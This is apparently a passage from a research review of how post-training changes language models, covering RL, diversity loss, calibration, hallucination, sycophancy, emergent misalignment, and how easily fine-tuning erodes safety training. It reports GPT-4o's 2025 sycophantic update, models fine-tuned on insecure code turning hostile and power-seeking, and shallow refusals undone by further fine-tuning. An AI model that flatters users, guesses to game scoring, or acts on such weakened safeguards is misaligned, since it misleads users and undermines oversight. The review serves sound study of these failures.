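Most of these experiments use small open models and short training runs. The largest models that Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion weights, and Zhang and colleagues' main model performed best after 460 training steps. DeepSeek's R1-Zero was far larger and trained for much longer, but its reported gain on AIME 2024 is in pass@1, so it doesn't show whether the base model could have matched it with enough attempts. In an earlier and much smaller maths model, DeepSeek found that RL improved accuracy without a matching gain in pass@k at large k, but tested this on only two benchmarks.

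Outsiders can't compare most leading commercial models with their base versions, which the companies don't release. Open developers have begun to publish longer reinforcement learning runs, such as the one for Olmo 3.1 Think, but we can't tell whether a longer run added abilities unless someone also tests the starting model with many attempts per problem.

Shen and colleagues ran RL on their chess models with 20 million weights for long enough to estimate the score at which improvement would stop. The estimates ranged from 12% to 47% of puzzles solved, and models with a lower pretraining loss generally had a higher limit. Estimating the limit for their larger chess models would have taken roughly ten times as much RL computing per run, and they consider similar experiments on frontier language models prohibitively expensive.

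## How does post-training change what the model says?

The dispute over new abilities is about maths, code and chess, where a program can check the answer. Most requests to an assistant have many acceptable answers, and post-training changes which of them the model gives. It makes answers more useful on average, but it can also make them overconfident and more alike, and make the model too quick to agree with the user. Training on one narrow task can change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks.

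### Following instructions

In 85% of comparisons, OpenAI's contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The figure fell to 71% when OpenAI added examples of the task to GPT-3's prompt, so prompting closed part of the gap.

The choice of training examples mattered too. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks written as instructions. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned only on their example answers 73% of the time, but preferred the FLAN and T0 models to that baseline only 30% and 27% of the time. This is probably because customers mostly wanted open-ended writing. Text generation and brainstorming made up 57% of their prompts, and classification less than 4%.

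InstructGPT could sometimes follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, although its fine-tuning data contained little of either. Contractors who hadn't produced any of the training data liked it about as much as those who had. OpenAI cautions that the model follows the preferences of a specific group, mostly OpenAI's contractors and researchers, rather than human values in general.

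*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares 13 versions of Olmo 3, a current 7-billion-weight model with an open training recipe. The base model solved 56% of GSM8K's school maths problems on a single attempt. Instruct, which answers directly, solved 80%, and Think, which reasons first, solved 93%. With 16 attempts, all the models solved 94% to 97%, so on this test post-training mainly made the model more reliable. On WildBench, which uses another model to grade helpfulness, the score rose from −2.0 for the base model to 6.1 for Instruct.

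Reinforcement learning alone had a much smaller effect. The RL-Zero models, which skip SFT and DPO, scored 49% on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, compared with 79% for Think. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, also trained without SFT, was similarly weak. Olmo 3's post-training data overlaps with IFEval and WildBench, so the gains on those tests may be somewhat inflated.

### Why answers become more alike

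Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, ran an early controlled test of how RLHF affects the variety of a model's outputs. They trained the 7-billion-weight LLaMA to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF, and sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from each model. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's, but contradicted each other about as often. GPT-4 chose the RLHF model's summaries more often, including for news articles, which the training hadn't covered.

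Kirk and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty reduced both quality and variety, although it ought to preserve variety. They saw no clear loss of variety in models trained to follow general instructions, possibly because the measures they used work best on short texts.

The ideal RLHF solution would preserve the variety among answers with the same reward. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that equally good answers don't get the same reward, because people prefer familiar text. They model the reward as

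r(y) = quality(y) + α log π₀(y)

where π₀ is the starting model and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. Putting this into the formula for the ideal model gives

π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ exp(quality(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally good answers, RLHF then raises the starting probabilities to the power γ and rescales them. Suppose a model knows three equally good jokes about coffee:

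| α/β | γ | First joke (%) | Second joke (%) | Third joke (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 65.8 | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 86.6 | 11.2 | 2.2 |

Zhang and colleagues tested for this bias using 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset, with both answers in each pair rated equally correct. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B's base model supplied the probabilities and 0.65 with another base model. The bias is statistically clear, but some of it may be good judgement, since a well-organised answer may be both more typical and better than an equally correct one. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so the size of γ can't be worked out from them.

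### How much variety each stage removes

Raters' taste can't be the only cause, because a model can lose much of its variety before preference training starts. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt from Olmo 3 and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each training stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

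| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Think's SFT examples came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this explains why Think lost so much more variety during SFT. The two losses aren't directly comparable, though, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT model, so its −38 reflects a partial recovery from an earlier, larger loss. The two versions also finished with almost the same variety, which suggests that the data affected when the variety was lost more than how much was lost in the end.

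Some of the loss of variety is useful, because it comes from giving fewer wrong answers. When the researchers compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on HumanEval's programming problems, but 83% remained on IFEval, where the model was giving fewer kinds of correct answer.

Creative writing shows the trade-off most clearly. By one measure, 16 stories from the base model had about as much variety as 6.9 completely different stories, compared with about 2.6 for Think and Instruct. A judge model chose the post-trained models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the judge was a post-trained OpenAI model and may be biased toward their style. Think's stories used more varied wording than the base model's, but their content was more alike.

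SFT can widen the range of a model's output as well as narrow it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's output can be more or less varied than the target text, depending on the model and dataset, and that fine-tuning can correct either problem. The training examples can also introduce particular habits. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's recurring stories about a lighthouse and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

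### Do all models give the same answers?

Models from different companies also give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and sampled 50 answers to each in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, on a scale where identical answers score 1. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

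These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good answers to the same request normally are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers expressing different ideas still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so this baseline explains only part of the effect. But neither study compared the models with people answering the same requests.

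The original study's best-known example was a request for a metaphor about time, where the answers seemed to form two groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated it with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and a weaver in 13.6%, and many rarer images made up the rest. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so the example shows real concentration but exaggerates how common it is. Jiang and colleagues can't tell why models from different companies give similar answers, but mention shared data sources and training on other models' output as possible causes.

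Users can recover some of the lost variety through the prompt. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers with a probability for each, instead of one answer. In creative writing, this increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about 67% of the base model's variety. When asked to name a US state in the usual way, models mostly answered California or Texas. With the new prompt, Claude 4 Sonnet's probabilities were close to each state's frequency in a pretraining corpus.

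Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when the model is used can't solve the problem alone, but they base this conclusion mainly on switching off Think's written reasoning. The prompting results suggest that much of the variety is still in the weights, although a user has to know how to ask for it.

### Confidence and invented facts

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Pretraining encourages calibration because it minimizes log-loss. Suppose that, as far as the model can tell, the answer to a certain kind of question is A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. Log-loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 70%, but the average reward for correct answers is highest when the model always says A. If reinforcement learning trains the model to do that, its probability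 for A approaches 100%, even though A is still right only 70% of the time.

OpenAI reported in 2023 that post-training made GPT-4 less well calibrated, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the method, lists this as a general risk. Worse calibration doesn't necessarily mean more false statements. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that even an ideal pretrained model would sometimes invent facts, and that post-training reduces this but worsens calibration. For example, on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

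SFT can also make a model make up facts more often. If the examples contain facts that aren't in the weights, the model learns to state things it has no basis for. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested this by varying the share of question-and-answer examples that contained new facts. The model learned the examples with new facts much more slowly than those that matched its existing knowledge. As it learned them, its tendency to give false answers rose linearly. Leaving out such examples or stopping the training early should therefore limit this increase.

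*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises two explanations from later work, both of which could be true of the same model. One is that a fine-tuned model's responses to unfamiliar questions resemble the responses to unfamiliar facts in its training examples. If so, including examples that answer such questions with "I don't know" should help. The other is that names learned in fine-tuning become more probable everywhere, even in unrelated contexts.

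In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep inventing facts partly because of how developers grade them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure of an answer scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer lost the model three points, guessing would raise its expected score only when it was more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because adding a few separate tests for invented facts would leave the incentive to guess in place.

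The same incentive can affect training directly. In RLVR, a program that checks only for the right number gives "I don't know" the same reward as a wrong answer. Human ratings may not correct this, since raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones (*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, 2025). The argument about incentives is convincing, but we can't tell from it how many false statements they cause.

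Developers can also train models to guess less. On a benchmark that gives no credit for abstaining, this would lower the models' scores and look like a loss of knowledge. Refusals similarly lowered Claude Opus's scores in Bojie Li's tests of rare facts.

### Flattery

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Preference ratings can encourage it because a rater may like an answer for agreeing with the user, even if the answer is wrong. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) summarises research by Sharma and others in which raters chose sycophantic answers over correct ones at a significant rate.

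RLHF can turn raters' slight preference into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose raters choose an agreeable answer over an equally good but blunter one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the agreeable answer's reward is higher by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The ideal RLHF solution multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by exp(0.2/β). With β at 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, the odds rise by a factor of about 55, so a model that was equally likely to give either answer would now give the agreeable one 98% of the time. With β at 0.5, the figure would be only 60%. Real training may stop well short of the ideal solution, but it still shifts the model toward the agreeable answer.

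*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reviews evidence that some, but not all, kinds of sycophancy can increase after RLHF. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that no amount of preference data can fix the problem, because the problem comes from asking people which answer is better. That seems too strong, because although more ratings of the same kind wouldn't help, developers could hide the user's opinion from raters or check whether a reward model favours agreement before using it in training.

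The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In an earlier explanation, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

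OpenAI had not wanted its model to be sycophantic. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's written rules for its models include a section against sycophancy. But the reward used in training evidently favoured sycophantic answers.

Training may not have been the only cause of the flattery. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted ChatGPT's system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede each conversation, from before and after OpenAI withdrew the update. He found differences that could have contributed. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change both its training and its system prompts, and acknowledged that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users.

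### Narrow training, broad changes

In 2025, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned post-trained models on examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws. As expected, the models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic and harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on the Betley study, reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

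In the experiment's controls, training on secure code didn't produce the effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. Insecure code therefore produces the effect only when the context makes the assistant's behaviour look careless or malicious.

One explanation is that fine-tuning selects a persona that the model learned in pretraining. To predict web text well, a network has to represent many kinds of writer, including dishonest and hostile ones. Post-training makes it write mostly as a helpful assistant, but the weights still represent the others. If a training example is much more likely to come from a malicious writer than from a helpful one, the easiest way to reduce the loss may be to make the malicious persona more probable in general.

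This could happen quickly. Suppose the model behaves like a careful assistant 99.9% of the time and a malicious one 0.1% of the time. Hidden flaws appear in 1% of the careful character's programs and 50% of the malicious one's. Each flawed program is therefore 50 times more likely under the malicious character, and by Bayes' rule, three of them would raise that character's share from 0.1% to 99%. If the user asks for flawed code for a class, both characters would provide it, so the example favours neither. Training doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but minimising the log-loss shifts the shares in the same direction.

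*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. The controls count against the simplest version of this view, because training on secure code should then also have caused some erosion. A more careful version might be that insecure code erodes safety training faster because it conflicts with that training more directly.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers have tested each explanation on different data and models, so the results can't show which is right. It also separates emergent misalignment from a simpler failure, in which fine-tuning makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The type of misbehaviour also varies with the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things.

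This is a problem for the idea that any bad training data would select the same villain. The persona explanation can allow for several bad characters, but researchers then need a way to predict which one a dataset will bring out. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* introduces a benchmark to make such predictions easier to test. The benchmark measures eight kinds of misbehaviour and pairs each harmful dataset with a similar harmless one.

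### Method, data or raters?

The loss of calibration is the change most clearly linked to the training method. Rewarding a model for right answers favours always giving the most likely answer, so the model can become overconfident even with perfect data and a perfect checker.

The training method also explains part of the loss of variety. Kirk and colleagues used their reward model only to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries, with no further training. Across different posts, the chosen summaries were at least as varied in wording and meaning as ordinary SFT summaries, while the RLHF model's summaries were slightly less varied, so the reward model alone doesn't account for the difference. But Olmo 3's RL-Zero kept 93% of its variety, so reinforcement learning doesn't always cause a large loss. The loss also depends on the reward, as RL-Zero kept 99% of its variety when rewarded for following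 instructions and 88% when rewarded for working code.

The training examples have the most influence on instruction following, invented facts after SFT and emergent misalignment. In all three cases, researchers got very different behaviour by changing the examples while keeping the training method the same. When problems arise in these areas, developers can look for the examples responsible and replace them.

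The biases toward flattery and familiar text start with the raters, and RLHF then amplifies them by an amount that depends on β. Collecting more ratings from the same kind of people won't remove these biases, because a reward model that predicts its raters perfectly will reproduce their mistakes.

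## How durable are the changes made by post-training?

Further fine-tuning can undo much of what post-training did, sometimes by accident. When a company fine-tunes an assistant on harmless examples for its own product, the model may also become less likely to refuse harmful requests. One explanation, based on compression, is that the model tends to revert to what it learned in pretraining because the pretraining corpus is so much larger than the post-training data.

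### Two datasets in one compressor

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this tendency elasticity in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They model training as compressing all of a model's training text together. A network of limited size can't compress all of it equally well, and it saves the most bits overall by compressing the largest dataset well.

Their theorem concerns a large dataset D₁, which stands for the pretraining text, a small dataset D₂ for the post-training examples, and an even smaller D₃ for some later fine-tuning. As D₃ grows, the compression of the other two changes at rates inversely proportional to their sizes:

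(change for D₂) / (change for D₁) ∝ |D₁| / |D₂|

Olmo 3 was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining text and about 45 billion tokens of post-training data, a ratio of about 120. If the constant of proportionality were 1, later fine-tuning that added 0.001 bits per token to the compressed size of the pretraining text would add 0.12 bits per token to that of the post-training text. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further.

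Ji and colleagues won a Best Paper award for this work in 2025 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. The theorem supports the idea less than it seems to, because it treats the three datasets as a single pool and ignores the order of training. A real model trains on them one after another and usually doesn't see the pretraining corpus again, which gives the last dataset an advantage that the theorem leaves out.

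The proof also assumes that the probabilities in all three datasets follow the same heavy-tailed curve, a Pareto distribution. Ji and colleagues name this as their main theoretical limitation. The constant of proportionality is roughly 1/α², where α is the curve's exponent, and the proof assumes α is large. If α were 5, the factor for Olmo 3 would drop from 120 to about 5.

The result also depends on overlap between the datasets. Suppose instead that each text could come from only one of them and that the model fitted the pool perfectly. Fine-tuning data that made the pool 1% larger would then lower the probability of every earlier text by about 1%, adding about 0.014 bits to its code. This increase would be the same for texts from the small dataset as for texts from the large one.

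Even the direction of the change is unclear. By the paper's formula, a higher value of its normalised measure means better compression, but a rise is described in the text as worse compression.

### Training backward and forward

The experiments don't depend on the proof. To test whether models resist change, Ji and colleagues split a fine-tuning dataset into three equal parts and saved a checkpoint after training on each. They had the checkpoints answer new prompts. They then trained the second checkpoint on the first one's answers (backward) and the first on the second one's (forward).

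| Model and fine-tuning data | Loss, backward | Loss, forward |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca (general instructions) | 0.1589 | 0.2018 |
| Llama 2 13B, Alpaca | 0.1772 | 0.1958 |
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 0.2540 | 0.2573 |
| Llama 2 7B, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.1909 | 0.2069 |
| Llama 2 7B, BeaverTails (safe conversation) | 0.2730 | 0.2809 |

Training backward gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons across models, datasets and pairs of checkpoints. This is unlikely to be chance, although some gaps were tiny, and the smallest was 0.1719 against 0.1721.

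The bigger problem is that the two losses are measured on different texts. If the earlier checkpoint's answers are more repetitive, any model will have a lower loss on them. A fairer test would take the loss on each set of answers and subtract the loss of the checkpoint that generated them. Every checkpoint was also already partly fine-tuned, so the experiment tests a return to an earlier stage of fine-tuning, not to the base model.

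A second experiment measured how quickly models revert to their earlier behaviour. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on a smaller number of negative ones. The models with more positive training produced more positive text at first, but they lost that tendency faster and ended up more negative. The decline then slowed, which the researchers attribute to the models nearing their pretrained behaviour. Tests on safe and unsafe conversation showed the same pattern.

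The initial drop was faster in larger Qwen models, across sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and in copies of TinyLlama that had trained on more text, up to 3 trillion tokens. On film reviews, the effect also appeared when DPO was used, when the positive and negative stages were swapped, and in a 72-billion-weight Qwen model.

This is better evidence than the loss comparison, but it doesn't isolate a pull toward the pretraining corpus. The second stage trained the models directly on the opposite behaviour, and a larger or better-trained model may learn faster from a few examples, whatever behaviour those examples show. Most of the models are also small and old by 2026 standards.

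### Later tests and rival explanations

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) found the same quick return in newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Safety-trained models soon became unsafe, and models with emergent misalignment behaved much better after a few steps on harmless data. The return was fast regardless of how long the first stage lasted, whereas Ji and colleagues had reported a faster return after more training.

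Their explanation doesn't involve the size of the corpus. Let S be the probability that the model gives an acceptable answer, aᵢ the probability that an acceptable answer continues with token i, and bᵢ the same for unacceptable answers. In the simplest version of the theory, each SFT step includes a pull on S in proportion to

−S Σ aᵢ² + (1 − S) Σ bᵢ²

A sum of squares is large when the answers are alike. Suppose S is 0.9, every acceptable answer starts with the same token, and the unacceptable ones start with ten different tokens equally often. The pull is then −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If the acceptable answers also start with ten different tokens equally often, the pull is only −0.08. Safety training that teaches one stock refusal should therefore be less durable than training on varied answers.

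To test this, Huang and colleagues wrote four sets of safe answers to the same prompts, ranging from a single fixed sentence to answers in ten styles. All the models started with the same safety score, but those trained on narrower sets lost their safety faster. This also happened when the second stage used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. This second result is the best evidence for a pull back, because the new data didn't teach unsafe answers. But the researchers couldn't measure the pull itself in models of this size, and their theory covers only SFT on limited data.

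*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers another explanation. The first updates on a harmless task may avoid the directions in the weights that safety depends on, but the curvature of the new task's loss steers later updates into them. Under the paper's conditions, the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so training for twice as long does 16 times the damage.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) accepts elasticity without testing it independently and applies it to individual training examples. It argues that the examples furthest from the model's own predictions contribute most to the model's return to its earlier behavior. Later work provides good evidence that safety training is fragile, but much less evidence that dataset size is the reason.

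### Covered abilities

A behaviour can also return quickly because the ability behind it is still in the weights. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) studied tasks with exact rules, so that they could examine how fine-tuning changed an ability inside the network. Fine-tuning rarely changed the underlying ability. It usually added a "wrapper", their term for a minimal change on top that made the ability seem to be gone. When they fine-tuned the model again on a task where the ability was useful, it started using the ability within a few training steps.

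This fits the evidence that old facts often survive an edit to the weights. It also fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, at least for behaviour that a short message can switch on. If a small change can hide an ability, another may restore it, however large the pretraining corpus is.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports a similar result for safety training. Fine-tuning a model on harmless data left its internal representation of safety in place but disrupted the link between that representation and refusal, mostly in the late feed-forward layers. The model could therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it. This result is consistent with the earlier finding that post-training changes the refusal direction while leaving the representation of facts mostly intact. The paper also finds that a few training examples whose updates conflict with safety, which earlier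 work had blamed for the damage, can cause it but aren't necessary for it.

Later training can likewise hide the effects of post-training without fully removing them. Huang and colleagues trained models on one behaviour, reversed it until their scores returned to the baseline, and then repeated the first training. The longer the first stage had been, the faster the models relearned the behaviour.

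Their measurements on Gemma 2 2B also show a trace of the first stage. In one safety run with 1,024 steps of initial training, the code for the first training set was still about 24% shorter than under the original model, although the model's behaviour had returned to the baseline. Some of that difference may come from the second stage, which used related text. But the code was only 16% shorter when the first stage lasted 128 steps, so the length of the initial training mattered too.

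A simple pull toward the pretraining distribution can't explain such a trace. The trace also means that a behavioural test can miss part of a model's history. Two models may refuse equally often, yet one may need much less training to change.

### Why refusals can be shallow

Safety training often acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer, as *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found using Gemma and Llama 2 models. A refusal usually opens with words such as "I cannot", and even a base model given that opening is likely to continue with a refusal, because such text normally continues that way. Training can therefore achieve a high refusal rate by changing the probabilities of the first few tokens and leaving the later ones nearly unchanged.

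If an answer to a harmful request doesn't start with a refusal, the later tokens provide little protection. Further fine-tuning can also change the outcome by shifting only a few probabilities. The 2024 paper proposes a fine-tuning loss that limits changes at the early positions. This protects the opening but doesn't by itself make the rest of the answer safer.

How shallow the changes are seems to depend on how developers do the training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that presents the training examples in stages. It measures how strongly each version suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe answers, up to position 128. Across three models, the staged version's total suppression was about three times as large. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version, on the paper's scale.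 The test answers came from the same distribution as the training data, so the effect may be smaller on other kinds of request. Suppression deep into an answer should help when the answer starts out unsafe, but it isn't the same as resistance to further fine-tuning.

### What the model forgets

Post-training can also damage older abilities, and SFT usually damages them more than reinforcement learning does. When Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT to teach a Qwen model maths, its scores on a set of older benchmarks fell sharply even when its maths improved only slightly. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, left those scores almost unchanged.

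The SFT result counts against the compression argument. If the size of the pretraining corpus protected what a model learned from it, fine-tuning on a small maths dataset shouldn't do so much harm. Some of the older benchmarks test skills from instruction tuning, but others test general knowledge and common sense, which come largely from pretraining.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model, measured on the new task. They first studied this in a small image network that had to label handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so many different labelings were correct. They then measured how much the network had forgotten about recognising clothes. A curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of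 how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

SFT doesn't have to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. On the digit task, SFT caused less forgetting when it used the set of correct labels calculated to be closest to the network's existing predictions. SFT on the output of a network trained with reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning itself.

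*Retaining by Doing* supports the main finding with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion weights, which learned instruction following, general knowledge or number puzzles. Reinforcement learning improved the target task without noticeably harming other abilities. Lowering the learning rate in SFT reduced forgetting, but the models learned the new task less well. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference in most cases, so the penalty doesn't explain why the models kept their older abilities.

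The paper instead attributes the reduced forgetting to training on the model's own current answers. SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training began still caused more forgetting than GRPO. Collecting new answers at the start of each pass over the data reduced the forgetting substantially, and it takes less compute than sampling at every step. Song Lai and others had suggested in 2025 that reinforcement learning forgets less because it also learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison is evidence against this, because training only on the model's own correct answers worked about as well as GRPO.

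Reinforcement learning's advantage over SFT in preserving old knowledge may depend on the starting model. In a toy example, *Retaining by Doing* represents the model as a single bell curve that has to move toward a new target. An SFT-like objective lost 0.64 of the overlap with the old target, and an RL-like objective lost 0.70. When the model had two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, the RL-like objective kept the old curve almost intact, while the SFT-like objective lost 0.12. A language model probably resembles the two-curve case more, because it can already give many kinds of answer.

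Shenfeld and colleagues ran their main language experiments on a model with only 3 billion weights, and they say they don't know why a larger shift on the new task damages old skills. A method that changes the model only slightly may also preserve older abilities well but still produce a new behaviour that later training can easily remove.

### Changing the pretraining data

If models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining, developers could change what the models learn at that stage. Ji and colleagues suggest cleaning the pretraining data, but consider it too expensive. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that filtering this data can build tamper-resistant safeguards into models whose weights anyone can download.

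The argument for filtering is that a few training steps can uncover knowledge the weights already hold but can't supply what they lack. To restore the missing facts, someone would have to find them and train the model on them, probably many times.

A filter may not have to catch every passage about a fact to keep a model from learning it. In the biography experiments, networks trained mostly on junk lost nearly all of their stored knowledge when they saw each fact a tenth as often. Removing nine-tenths of the passages about a rare fact might therefore keep a model from learning most of it, though those experiments weren't designed to test filters.

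Filtering training data has limits even when it works. A model can still use the missing information if a user puts a document containing it in the prompt, and it may work out some of it from harmless science. Filtering also suits facts better than behaviour. Developers could remove a specialised topic from the corpus, but they couldn't remove every example of dishonesty without losing much of the fiction, history and news.

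To shape behaviour, developers can instead add text to the pretraining data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on corpora containing different amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems. Extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave noticeably worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

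This is stronger causal evidence than a comparison of finished models, because the researchers controlled the pretraining data. It fits the view that post-training builds on tendencies the base model already has. But the researchers deliberately increased the share of these documents, so we can't infer from the size of the effect how much the discussion of AI in an ordinary corpus matters. The models are also small by current standards.

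Both approaches are hard to apply to an existing model. A developer who finds a fault in the SFT examples can repeat the SFT stage, which took about two days for Olmo 3, but repeating the main pretraining stage would take about 44 days.
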